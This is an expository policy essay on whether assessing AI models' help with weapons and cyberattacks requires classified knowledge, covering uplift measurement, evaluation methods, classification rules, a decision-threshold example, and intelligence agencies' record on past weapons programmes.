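# Does Assessing Catastrophic AI Misuse Require Classified Knowledge?

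## What a misuse assessment involves and what is kept secret

A misuse assessment estimates whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model would help someone carry out a serious attack, usually with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or against computer systems. AI developers run these assessments before they release a model, and governments have begun to run their own. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) counts twelve developers that had published policies on severe risks by April 2026. Such policies generally require the developer to add safeguards, limit access to selected users or keep the model inside the company if it tests above a stated level of ability.

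People disagree about who can do these assessments well. Some think they require secret weapons data, intelligence reports and years of work in a national laboratory, which only security agencies can bring together. Others think nearly everything an assessor needs is public or can come from a few people with security clearances. The dispute matters because whoever has the necessary knowledge has a strong claim to be the assessor, and assessors have some power over the companies whose models they assess.

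US security agencies have recently gained a larger role in assessing AI models. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directs several agencies to build "a classified benchmarking process" (in effect, a secret set of standard tests) for the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for signals intelligence and the security of government systems, decides after consulting other officials which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government up to 30 days of early access, on terms that officials settled in early August, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman,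 chief executive of the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA decides which models are covered through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Under the order, agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

The main civilian rival is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed in May 2026 over who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). A month later, US Senator Budd wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). A 2024 US memorandum on AI had set out a division of labour, but this lapsed when the president replaced the memorandum in June 2026 (White House, *Fact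 Sheet*, 2026).

Whether an assessor needs secrets is hard to answer for "assessment" as a whole. It gets easier once the work is in pieces.

### The six steps

Assessors do not all divide the work in the same way, and some skip parts of it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and weapons specialists at Nemesys Insights, comes close to the full sequence and can serve as the example. The researchers asked non-experts to plan attacks on paper, some with a model's help and some without.

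1. Describe a threat actor and a route to harm. The threat actor is the person, group or state that the assessor imagines misusing the model, with stated skills, money and aims. Gupta and colleagues chose people with a little science. For the biological scenarios that meant at least one college-level course, but no finished degree in the field. Each participant received a persona with a life history and a motive, and a scenario divided into stages.
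2. Establish what that actor could do without the model. Here a comparison group worked with an ordinary search engine.
3. Write test tasks and an answer key, the reference against which someone will mark the answers right or wrong. A multiple-choice question has an obvious key. An attack plan has none, so the team wrote a scoring guide covering the accuracy, completeness and likely success of each stage.
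4. Get the model to perform at its best, which testers call elicitation. A model that its testers handle badly looks weaker than it is.
5. Mark the results. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. One panel took the technical content and another the operational side, such as the chance that security forces would step in.
6. Turn the marks into a judgment of risk. Gupta and colleagues fixed a rule for this: the model's effect had to be statistically significant and big enough to matter.

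The last two steps can give different results. Across the weapon types, specialists sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, but the comparison with the search-engine group confirmed a material effect only for radiological weapons. An assessor who relied on the ratings alone would have reported a much more alarming result.

A negative result is also weaker evidence than a positive one. David Krueger, a machine learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month the developer Anthropic conceded that extensive testing had not ruled out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. When tests are inconclusive, someone still has to decide, and an agency that knows more about those state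 programmes has an obvious argument for making that decision.

### Measuring uplift

Most assessors want to measure uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of carrying out a harmful task compared with the tools the person already has. In its simplest form, uplift is the chance of success with the model minus the chance without it.

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

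In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, novices with only the internet got about 5% of a set of computer-based biology tasks right. With language models to help, they got just over 17%. That is an uplift of about 12 percentage points, or a more than threefold rise, which sounds larger. The choice of scale matters most when success is rare. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000 is a fourfold rise but an uplift of 0.3 percentage points.

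How much a model adds depends on what the person using it could have done without it. A perfect answer adds very little if any search engine would have turned it up in a minute, and even a mediocre answer may add a lot for someone who would otherwise have been stuck. Assessors therefore cannot judge how much the model added from its output alone, however frightening that output looks.

The starting point also differs between actors. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, lone actors gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, and their lack of practical skill still holds them back. States start from a high level and may gain less in relative terms, but even a modest gain could matter more for them because they can combine it with specialist staff and advanced laboratories. An uplift figure for a model is therefore not very informative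 unless it specifies the actor.

### Three kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest kind of assessment. Testers give the model a fixed list of questions or tasks and score the answers, often automatically. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions, written by virologists with doctoral training, about problems that come up in laboratory work. Anyone with access can repeat such a test on the next model, which is useful when new models arrive every few weeks. But question sets don't measure what a person could do with the model's help. By early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 was outscoring 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, pointed out that it was still unclear whether a novice could use that ability to do anything in a laboratory.

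In expert red teaming, specialists act as someone trying to misuse the model. They can follow up a promising answer and notice dangers that nobody thought to list. But as Zhang notes, a different expert with a different budget may get a different result. There is also usually no comparison group. Red teaming can establish that a model can give some piece of dangerous help, but that doesn't show how much the help would change an ordinary user's chances of success.

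Trials can measure directly how much a model helps, by assigning people at random to work with or without it and comparing how they do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory, on tasks that together stand in for the work of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). These numbers are too small to suggest that the models made people do worse. More people succeeded at growing cells, an easier task, with the models than without (68.8% against 55.3%), but the gap fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range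 from 0.74 to 2.62.

Trials address the right question, but their results are slow and, as that range shows, imprecise. The participants finished in August 2025 and the results came out in February 2026, by which time developers had moved on to stronger models. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, commissioned a similar trial on cyberattacks with 157 participants, which the research organisation RAND describes in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

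### Four things called classified knowledge

When someone argues that only a security agency can assess a model, "classified knowledge" may refer to any of four different things.

The most familiar kind of secret information is weapons data, which covers how a weapon works, what goes into it and how to make it. An assessor would want this data to check whether the model's answers are correct.

Intelligence about adversaries covers who is trying to get a weapon, what skills and materials they have, and where they are stuck. It helps assessors choose a threat actor and judge what that actor could do unaided, but grading technical answers requires separate knowledge.

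Agencies also have secret methods and tools. In cyber work, these might include ways of breaking into systems, or knowledge of flaws in software that its makers have not found. The NSA's classified tests are another example.

The last item is the experience of staff with security clearances who have spent their careers working on weapons or monitoring people who want them. They may quickly see that a plan would fail, even if they can't point to a document that proves it.

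The distinction matters because people tend to apply an argument that holds for one of the four to another. For example, a laboratory's monopoly on nuclear design data is not evidence that the answer key for a virology test must be secret. The four also differ in how they can be shared. An agency can lend a document or summarise an intelligence report, but experience stays with the person who has it.

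### How information becomes classified

Classified information is information that a government restricts, by law or order, to people with a security clearance and a need to know. The main American rules are in President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order still defined the three levels of secrecy in August 2026, according to *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions*, a statement by the head of the government's Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO). The levels depend on the harm that officials expect from disclosure: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret.

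Under the order, information becomes classified only when an authorized official decides to classify it. The official must be able to identify or describe the likely damage from disclosure. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons of mass destruction, intelligence sources and methods, and the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure. The government must also own or control the information, or have had it produced. So if a company's own staff write biology questions from published papers for its own AI testing, the order gives officials no power to classify the questions, however sensitive they are. Nuclear weapons information is the main exception, because a separate legal category called Restricted Data can cover it from the moment anyone creates it.

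A leak does not by itself end classification, so a document can be officially secret and also on the internet, where it may have been collected as training data for a model. Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that no single fact does, so a government test made entirely of public facts could be classified as a whole. But the order forbids classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security, which leaves a great deal of biology unclassified.

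To see classified information, a person needs a favourable decision on eligibility (the clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know that particular information. People outside government often overlook the need to know, but without it even an assessor with a Top Secret clearance may have no right to see the one report that matters. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, traces the practice to 1940, when civilian scientists working on weapons research adopted it, partly to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. General Leslie Groves then enforced it strictly in the Manhattan Project, the effort to build the atomic bomb. It kept the project hidden, but it also caused a significant delay at least once because people could not get the results they needed from one another.

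Controlled unclassified information ranks below all of these. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* defines it as information that the government, or someone acting for it, creates or holds, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Approved recipients can use it without a security clearance. An agency can use this category to share sensitive test material with a company while keeping it off the open internet.

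### Skill that documents do not carry

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) compares it to cooking, where a good recipe book will not make anyone a Michelin-starred chef. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any language model, as one would expect if novices needed to watch someone do the work.

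The evidence that tacit knowledge is a barrier models cannot help people overcome is weaker than it first looked. Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so some participants may have failed because they followed bad instructions. The advice from 2026 models was more accurate.

Tacit knowledge complicates all four kinds of secret. Weapons data that seem complete may leave out what a technician knows to do, so an answer key built from documents can make a task look easier than it is. An intelligence report that a group has obtained instructions does not establish whether anyone in the group can follow them. Secret tools need practised operators. The experience of cleared staff is itself mostly tacit knowledge, so they cannot simply write it down and pass it on.

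But tacit knowledge need not be secret. A university virologist with twenty years of laboratory experience has plenty of it and may never have applied for a clearance. Nuclear weapons design is different because people can learn it by doing almost only inside classified programmes, so nearly everyone who has the skill also has a clearance.

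## How to tell whether a secret would change the verdict

People who say that misuse assessment depends on classified knowledge can mean one of three things. The strongest version is that no assessment is valid without it. A weaker version is that assessors need it only for certain threats or steps, such as checking answers about nuclear weapons design. The mildest is that secrets improve an assessment that would be sound anyway. A company or civilian body shouldn't judge these risks alone if the strongest version is right, but if only the mildest is right, it can go ahead and use whatever help the agencies offer.

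### Who claims what

The British government made the strongest claim in late 2023, while setting up the body now called UK AISI. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security". He argued from trust, saying that developers should not mark their own homework and that only states have the legitimacy to keep people safe, and did not mention secrets. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published days later, gave a further reason: such evaluations "require access to very sensitive knowledge".

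Yet the same paper said that tests of whether AI helps with cybercrime, biology, chemistry and acquiring weapons would draw heavily on experts both inside and outside government. Perhaps the government meant that outsiders could contribute but only a state could put the whole assessment together, which is a weaker claim than the one it made.

Microsoft came close to the British position in May 2026, when its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* described the expertise behind national-security testing as "uniquely held" by CAISI, UK AISI and the agencies they work with. But expertise is not the same as classified information, and the two bodies it named are civilian (UK AISI is part of the Cabinet Office). Microsoft was also announcing new agreements with both, so it had little reason to question their importance.

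People who say that only some threats require secrets are usually thinking of nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models. In November 2024 Wendin Smith, a senior official there, called the agency's expertise "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation", according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Marina Favaro of Anthropic said in the same article that the government had expertise needed for "certain national security risks". Anthropic later explained that nuclear weapons information is so sensitive that a private company would struggle to evaluate the risk alone.

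None of these statements applies to biology or hacking. The Department of Energy says in *AI* that it leads the government's tests for nuclear and radiological risk through NNSA, but only coordinates with others on chemical and biological threats. The classified tests in the June 2026 executive order cover only hacking.

Many civilian evaluators and independent researchers favor the mildest version. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026), CAISI's director, Chris Fall, emphasized "independent, rigorous measurement science". By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Its agreements with developers also support testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies may take part. Senator Budd's office took a similar position in the letter about CAISI's publications, which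 called the NSA's expertise "critical" but asked that CAISI keep working alongside the agency and publish what it can.

*IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects responses from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Rosen counted classified benchmarks among the order's "important steps". A colleague, Theo Bearman, objected that independent evaluators had no apparent role, although they could share the workload and improve the results.

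Anthropic's position seems to vary with the threat. In a submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) reported that its own tests had found Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better at supporting parts of biological weapons development, and that exercises with the American and British institutes had confirmed this. On nuclear weapons, by contrast, the company said it needed the government from the start. In the submission, Anthropic also asked for a civilian agency to write national-security tests in consultation with the intelligence agencies, and for classified computers to run them on.

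### Public already, or possible to share

One reply is that the knowledge an assessor needs is already public. The best example is the study by Gupta and colleagues, which used outside specialists to cover all four weapon types. Its findings informed decisions about safeguards and release.

The nuclear part of that study supports the argument less than it seems to, though. Participants planned how to acquire what they needed, move it and get it across a border. The nuclear scenario did not include planning the production of a weapon, whereas the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios did. So the study provides little evidence about whether an assessor could judge help with nuclear weapons design from public knowledge, and the case for needing secrets is strongest for design.

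Supporters of the public-knowledge reply can also cite the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), which found that most of the critical expertise for responding to AI-related security crises is outside government. The eight kinds of expert it lists are people who know about AI systems, including red teamers, safety engineers and hardware specialists. This is good evidence that an agency working alone would be short of people who can get the best out of a model, but it doesn't show who can grade the model's answers.

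Outside assessments may also be weak for more ordinary reasons than a lack of secret information. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators get inconsistent access to models, limited information that they often cannot verify, and days rather than weeks to do the work. A developer could fix all of these problems without anyone getting a security clearance.

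The other reply is that agencies can share what they know. NNSA, for example, gave Anthropic a list of warning signs written so that the company's staff could see it. A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) proposes having federally funded research centres run the secret tests and report to the agencies. Universities or non-profits usually manage these centres, which already do classified work. The director of the NSA would still make the final decision.

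People who give this reply accept that secrets matter but deny that the agency holding them has to be the assessor. This claims less than the reply that everything is public, but it depends on the agency's willingness to cooperate. The two replies are compatible, because one may be right about biology and the other about nuclear weapons.

### A rule from medicine

Much of this argument is about whether secret knowledge is relevant, and it nearly always is to some degree. A more useful test is that an assessor needs a secret only if learning it could change the decision. Sexton (2026) comes close to this test in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. Sexton wants assessors to consult agencies whose classified information "may materially influence whether a model is safe to release".

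Doctors use the same rule when they order tests. As *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* puts it, "Tests are only useful if the result is likely to influence patient management." Pauker and Kassirer first described the method in 1975, starting with the probability of disease at which a doctor would be indifferent between treating and not treating a patient. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* sets out the two thresholds they later added for cases where an imperfect test is available. The test is worth doing only if the probability of disease falls between these two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should rule out the disease without testing, and above the upper one, the doctor should start treatment without waiting for a test.

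The method also applies to AI models if "treat" is replaced with "hold the model back". *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives similar advice: identify the decision before choosing the threat, the ability to look for, and the level that counts as dangerous.

### A worked example

The numbers that follow are an illustration and don't describe any real test or model.

Suppose that releasing a dangerous model costs 100 and holding back a safe one costs 10. The units don't matter, and the right decision costs nothing. If the probability that the model is dangerous is p, then:

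expected loss from releasing = 100 × p

expected loss from holding back = 10 × (1 − p)

The two are equal when p is 1/11, or about 9%. The assessor should hold the model back if p is higher than that and release it if p is lower.

Suppose an agency offers a classified test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The assessor has already run every open test, and p reflects the results. The value of the classified test is therefore what it adds to the open evidence.

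Say the open evidence puts p at 5%. Without the classified test the assessor releases the model, with an expected loss of 5. To see what the test adds, imagine 1,000 models with the same open evidence, of which 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. The test flags 45 of the dangerous ones and 95 of the safe ones. A flagged model therefore has a 32% chance of being dangerous (45 out of 140), which is well above 9%, so the assessor now holds it back. A model that passes has a chance of only 0.6% (5 out of 860), so the assessor releases it. The remaining losses come from the dangerous models that the test misses and the safe ones that it flags:

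expected loss with the test = (0.05 × 0.10 × 100) + (0.95 × 0.10 × 10) = 0.5 + 0.95 = 1.45

The test has cut the expected loss from 5 to 1.45, which is a large gain.

If p is 60% on the open evidence, the assessor holds the model back, with an expected loss of 4. A flag from the classified test would raise the probability to 93%, and a pass would lower it to 14%. Both are above the 9% threshold, so the assessor holds the model back either way and the test has no value for this decision. An assessor who released the model if it passed would have an expected loss of 6.4, which is worse than the 4 expected without the test.

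| Probability of danger on open evidence | After a flag | After a pass | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.3% | 0.06% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% | 5 | 1.45 | 3.55 |
| 30% | 79% | 4.5% | 7 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 93% | 14% | 4 | 4 | 0 |

This classified test can affect the decision only if the assessor's initial probability of danger is between about 1% and 47%. These limits are easiest to find with odds. A flag multiplies the odds of danger by 9 (90% divided by 10%), and a pass divides them by 9. The threshold probability of 1/11 is the same as odds of 1 to 10. A flag can therefore raise the odds above the threshold only if they start above 1 to 90, a probability of about 1%. A pass can lower them below the threshold only if they start below 9 to 10, or about 47%.

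The claim that no assessment is valid without secrets is true only if open evidence leaves every model, for every threat, in the range where a secret could change the decision. One model that is plainly too weak to help anyone, or plainly too dangerous to release, is enough to refute it. The 60% case also shows that a secret can improve an assessment without being needed. If the secret moves the estimate from 60% to 93% or 14%, the assessor knows more but makes the same decision.

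The limits depend on the quality of the test. A perfect test would be worth 4 even at 60%, because it would identify the four models in ten that are safe to release. No test can be worth more than the loss the assessor already expects, so outsiders can calculate the most a secret could be worth without seeing it.

They also shift with the stakes. If releasing a dangerous model counted as a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, the assessor would hold back any model with more than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, and the classified test could change the decision only if that chance were between about 0.01% and 0.9%. At 5%, the test would no longer matter, because the assessor would hold the model back whatever the result. So two people who agree about everything in the classified file can still disagree about whether an assessor needs to see it, if they weigh the harm differently.

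### What the example leaves out

The calculation assumes that the assessor knows how often the classified test is wrong, but outsiders don't know this for real classified tests. The memo published by the Federation of American Scientists warns that the NSA's process could restrict models that don't deserve it or pass ones that do, with no outside party equipped to catch either mistake. The error rates greatly affect the result. If the test catches only 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 40% of safe ones, it should change the verdict only when the starting probability is between about 6% and 13%. At a starting probability of 5%, the test shouldn't change the verdict, and an assessor who trusted it anyway would hold back many safe models.

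The White House has not published the testing framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" in Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that some details should stay secret because attackers could use them, but sees no reason to hide definitions and criteria. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the red-teaming benchmarks classified while publishing a screen that would tell developers whether their model is due for review. Neither proposal would reveal how accurate the secret tests are, though an agency could probably publish error rates without revealing the questions.

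However, it may not know them, because nobody has a large collection of models already proven dangerous on which to try out a test. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), which models such testing mathematically, treats a test result as a lower bound on what AI systems can do. So a pass probably deserves less trust than the 90% and 10% in the example imply. Good results on invented cases also don't guarantee good results in real use. A filter that Anthropic built from NNSA's warning signs raised no false alarms in testing but raised some in real use.

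The example also ignores delay. At a starting probability of 5%, the classified test saves 3.55, so if the loss from waiting for the result is greater than that, the assessor should go ahead without it. Sexton points out that new models come out every few months, while some government agencies take years to act, and that getting classified information would be more cumbersome for private auditors than for a government agency. But a hurried classified test may be less accurate than a careful open one. Bearman wants agencies to be able to use the whole 30-day window, and notes that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time developers gave them.

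Real assessors also have more than two options, including stronger safeguards and limited access. Sexton recommends giving defenders of critical infrastructure access first. Developers might still learn what to fix from a secret that cannot change the decision to hold a model back. In the 60% case, a classified test could be very useful if it identified the dangerous answers, even though a pass or a flag alone would have no value.

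The most serious omission is a route to harm that nobody thought to test. The example treats the 5% as a fair summary of the open evidence, but that figure covers only the dangers on the assessor's list. Suppose the assessor has put the risk at 0.5%, low enough to skip the classified test, and an intelligence report then reveals that a hostile group is stuck on a problem the model is good at solving. The assessor reasoned correctly from a wrong starting figure, and nothing in the open evidence would have shown the error. An agency could correct it by asking for one extra test task without explaining why, but someone with access to the intelligence would still have to notice that the task was missing.

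## Describing who might misuse a model, with and without intelligence

Assessors choose test tasks by imagining someone who wants to do harm, and they can easily imagine the wrong person. Intelligence can correct their assumptions in the first two steps of an assessment, identifying the threat actor and estimating what that actor could do unaided.

Knowing which part of an attack a group is stuck on can matter a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has four steps, all of which must succeed, and that a model raises the chance of success at one of them from 10% to 90%. Without the model, one group has a 10% chance at each step. Another has a 90% chance at three of the steps and a 10% chance at the one where the model helps.

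bad at everything: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01% without the model; 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.09% with it

stuck on one step: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 7.3% without the model; 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 65.6% with it

The model gives both groups the same help and makes both nine times as likely to succeed. But the uplift is 0.08 percentage points for the first group and about 58 for the second. An assessor can measure the help at that one step by testing the model. To find out whether a group like the second exists, the assessor needs information about real people, some of which may be secret.

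### Capability and risk

A capability test shows whether a model could help a certain kind of person do a certain task. A risk estimate also has to cover whether anyone will use the model that way and succeed. Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its Claude models, that evaluations give evidence of capability but cannot demonstrate that anyone would use that capability to develop a biological weapon.

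A crude formula shows how far apart the two can be:

extra attacks per year = serious attempts per year × uplift per attempt

Suppose tests put the uplift at 2 percentage points. If someone makes a serious attempt once every ten years, the model adds one attack every 500 years. If there are five serious attempts a year, it adds one every ten years. The test result is the same in both cases, but the risk is 50 times higher in the second. The formula is too simple, because it leaves out people who would try only because they had the model and treats every attack as equally bad. Testing the model wouldn't settle either point.

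There is little public evidence about the number of attempts. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* counts only two known efforts by non-state groups or individuals to make and release airborne biological weapons or anthrax. One was by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s, and the other was the anthrax letters of 2001. A rate estimated from two cases could be wrong by a large factor, and agencies may know of attempts that never became public.

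For now, expert opinion fills some of the gap. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over 100 national security specialists. Of these, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. Some of these experts have presumably seen classified reports, but a reader can't tell how much those reports influenced their answers.

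A developer can avoid the problem by acting on capability alone. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it turned on stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific or technical background who tried to develop such weapons. It did not have to estimate how many people with that background wanted such a weapon.

This approach also restricts harmless users. Anthropic launched a later model, Claude Fable 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut the number of biology requests that the system diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The improvement came from a more precise filter, and Anthropic did not credit any new intelligence. The company cited the American agencies' public threat assessment as evidence that capable hostile actors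 exist.

### Threat actors in developers' policies

Most developers describe a threat actor in the thresholds of their safety policies, though often vaguely. Zhang collected every description of a threat actor from the twelve published policies and found none in those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Amazon's threat actor is "a non-subject matter expert" and Google DeepMind's is "low to medium resourced actors". The coding company Magic was unusually specific about cyberattacks, describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing.

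If a policy refers to a "well-resourced" actor without defining the term, testers have to decide for themselves how much money and patience to assume. Zhang gives the example of how many tries a model should get at a task. A model that succeeds once in 100 tries may be useless to someone who can run only five, but very useful to someone who can run all 100 and check the results.

Zhang proposes describing every threat actor by six attributes, each with several levels: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. RAND's scheme for judging who might steal a model shows how concrete such a profile can be. One of its five levels describes a single person who is competent in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment.

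Writing profiles like these doesn't require a security clearance. Zhang derived the levels from published work on terrorism, biosecurity and computer security. An assessor could use them to make two tests comparable, or to notice that a trial with undergraduates gives little evidence about a team of experts. But even a clear, detailed profile may not match anyone who exists.

Anthropic's own categories for chemical and biological weapons combine the two kinds of judgment. *CB Threat Models*, by hugobowne, summarises how the company applied them to its model Claude Mythos Preview. The more demanding threshold concerns significant help to actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" in making weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities fell short of this threshold, partly because it was poor at judging how complex an experiment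 needed to be. In the less demanding category, the company also rated the catastrophic risk as "very low but not negligible", a rating that has to include some view of which actors exist and what they are likely to do.

### How much agencies have known

Relying on security agencies for that view makes sense only if they have good information. Their record on secret weapons programmes is mixed.

The Soviet biological programme is the best argument for secret intelligence. Western governments learned how large it was mainly from defectors. One was Ken Alibek, a microbiologist who had been second in command of Biopreparat, the programme's central organisation, and defected to the United States in 1992. Anthropic mentions the case in its misuse report because most of Biopreparat's thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Alibek described scientists who learned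 the real purpose only when promoted into an inner circle. An outsider could have read those researchers' papers, or even interviewed them, without discovering the programme's purpose.

However, the agencies depended on a few people deciding to leave. Alibek left only after the Soviet Union had dissolved. An assessor who had asked about the programme ten years earlier would probably have got a much vaguer answer.

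Iraq shows that agencies can also be confident and wrong. In 2002, American agencies estimated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) recounts that inspectors after the invasion found no attempt to restart nuclear weapons production after 1991, no biological stockpiles or mobile biological factories and no substantial chemical stockpiles. The commission, chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, had full access to the documents behind the estimates and called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments.

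The commission blamed poor collection, serious errors of analysis and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions. The case on biological weapons, for example, depended mainly on one human source, code-named Curveball, who turned out to be a fabricator. The analysts believed what they wrote, and the commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence.

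An assessor who had based a threat actor on the 2002 estimate would have imagined a state with mobile biological factories and tested models for the kinds of help such a state might want. To remedy this kind of error, the commission wanted policymakers to press analysts on how they had reached a conclusion and what else might be true. Outside assessors can't do this when they receive only the conclusion because the evidence is too secret to share.

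The agencies made the opposite mistake with al-Qaeda. Before the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, they had limited insight into the group's biological programme and judged it "highly unlikely" that al-Qaeda had acquired two particular agents. The WMD Commission found that the programme was further along than the agencies had thought, especially in its work on an agent the Commission called Agent X. The programme had run for two years before the attacks of September 11 and used several sites, two of which had commercial equipment and specially trained operators.

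The commission acknowledged that the agencies had correctly judged that al-Qaeda had little ability to cause mass casualties with such weapons. So the agencies had a fair idea of the overall danger but not of how far the work had progressed, and an assessor would want to know both. CBS News' *Al Qaeda's Bio Weapons* reports that the commission kept the agent's real name out of the public report so that al-Qaeda would not learn what the United States had discovered. A reader without a clearance could therefore know that the group had made progress with a dangerous agent but could not write a test task about that agent.

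These failures may give too gloomy a picture, because a commission set up after a disaster will mostly find mistakes. In the same letter to the president, the commissioners credited the agencies with "some solid intelligence successes", and their chapter on Libya has a section on the reasons for success there. But they also wrote that the United States knew "disturbingly little" about the weapons programmes of many of its most dangerous adversaries, and even less about their intentions.

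### What an open study found out about Aum Shinrikyo

The most detailed account of why a group failed to make biological weapons is public. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, after trying and failing to use biological weapons. For *Aum Shinrikyo*, Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) studied both efforts by interviewing and exchanging letters with the cult's former leaders. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the project.

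Some of the interviewees were on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, writes that key members had apparently never been questioned in any detail about the biological work. The Japanese authorities had access to these witnesses for years but cared more about the chemical weapons, which had caused casualties. Police had also collected samples after neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

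The cult failed despite having money and educated members. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and put a man with graduate training in virology in charge of the biological work. But he was not a microbiologist and had little practical feel for handling bacteria. The cult most likely failed because it never obtained a harmful strain. Bleek thinks that even with one, its members would have struggled to grow the organism, would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it and would have spread it so badly that few other people would have fallen ill.

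The cult was closer to the group in the earlier arithmetic that is bad at everything. A model that solved only one of its problems would probably have made little difference, but one that could coach its members through every stage might have made much more. An assessor with this cult in mind should therefore test for sustained help as well as answers to separate questions.

The study also suggests that different weapons call for different tests. At its launch, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas people with the right training can make chemical weapons by following a recipe (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). If he is right, written instructions are more worrying for chemical weapons than for bacterial ones, at least in the hands of trained chemists.

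The research was open only in a qualified sense, since the researchers needed the Japanese government's cooperation to meet the prisoners, and Danzig has worked as a consultant to American intelligence agencies. They also had to rely on what people remembered, or chose to say, more than fifteen years later. Their explanation of how the cult came to have a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax is plausible but, as Bleek concedes, speculative.

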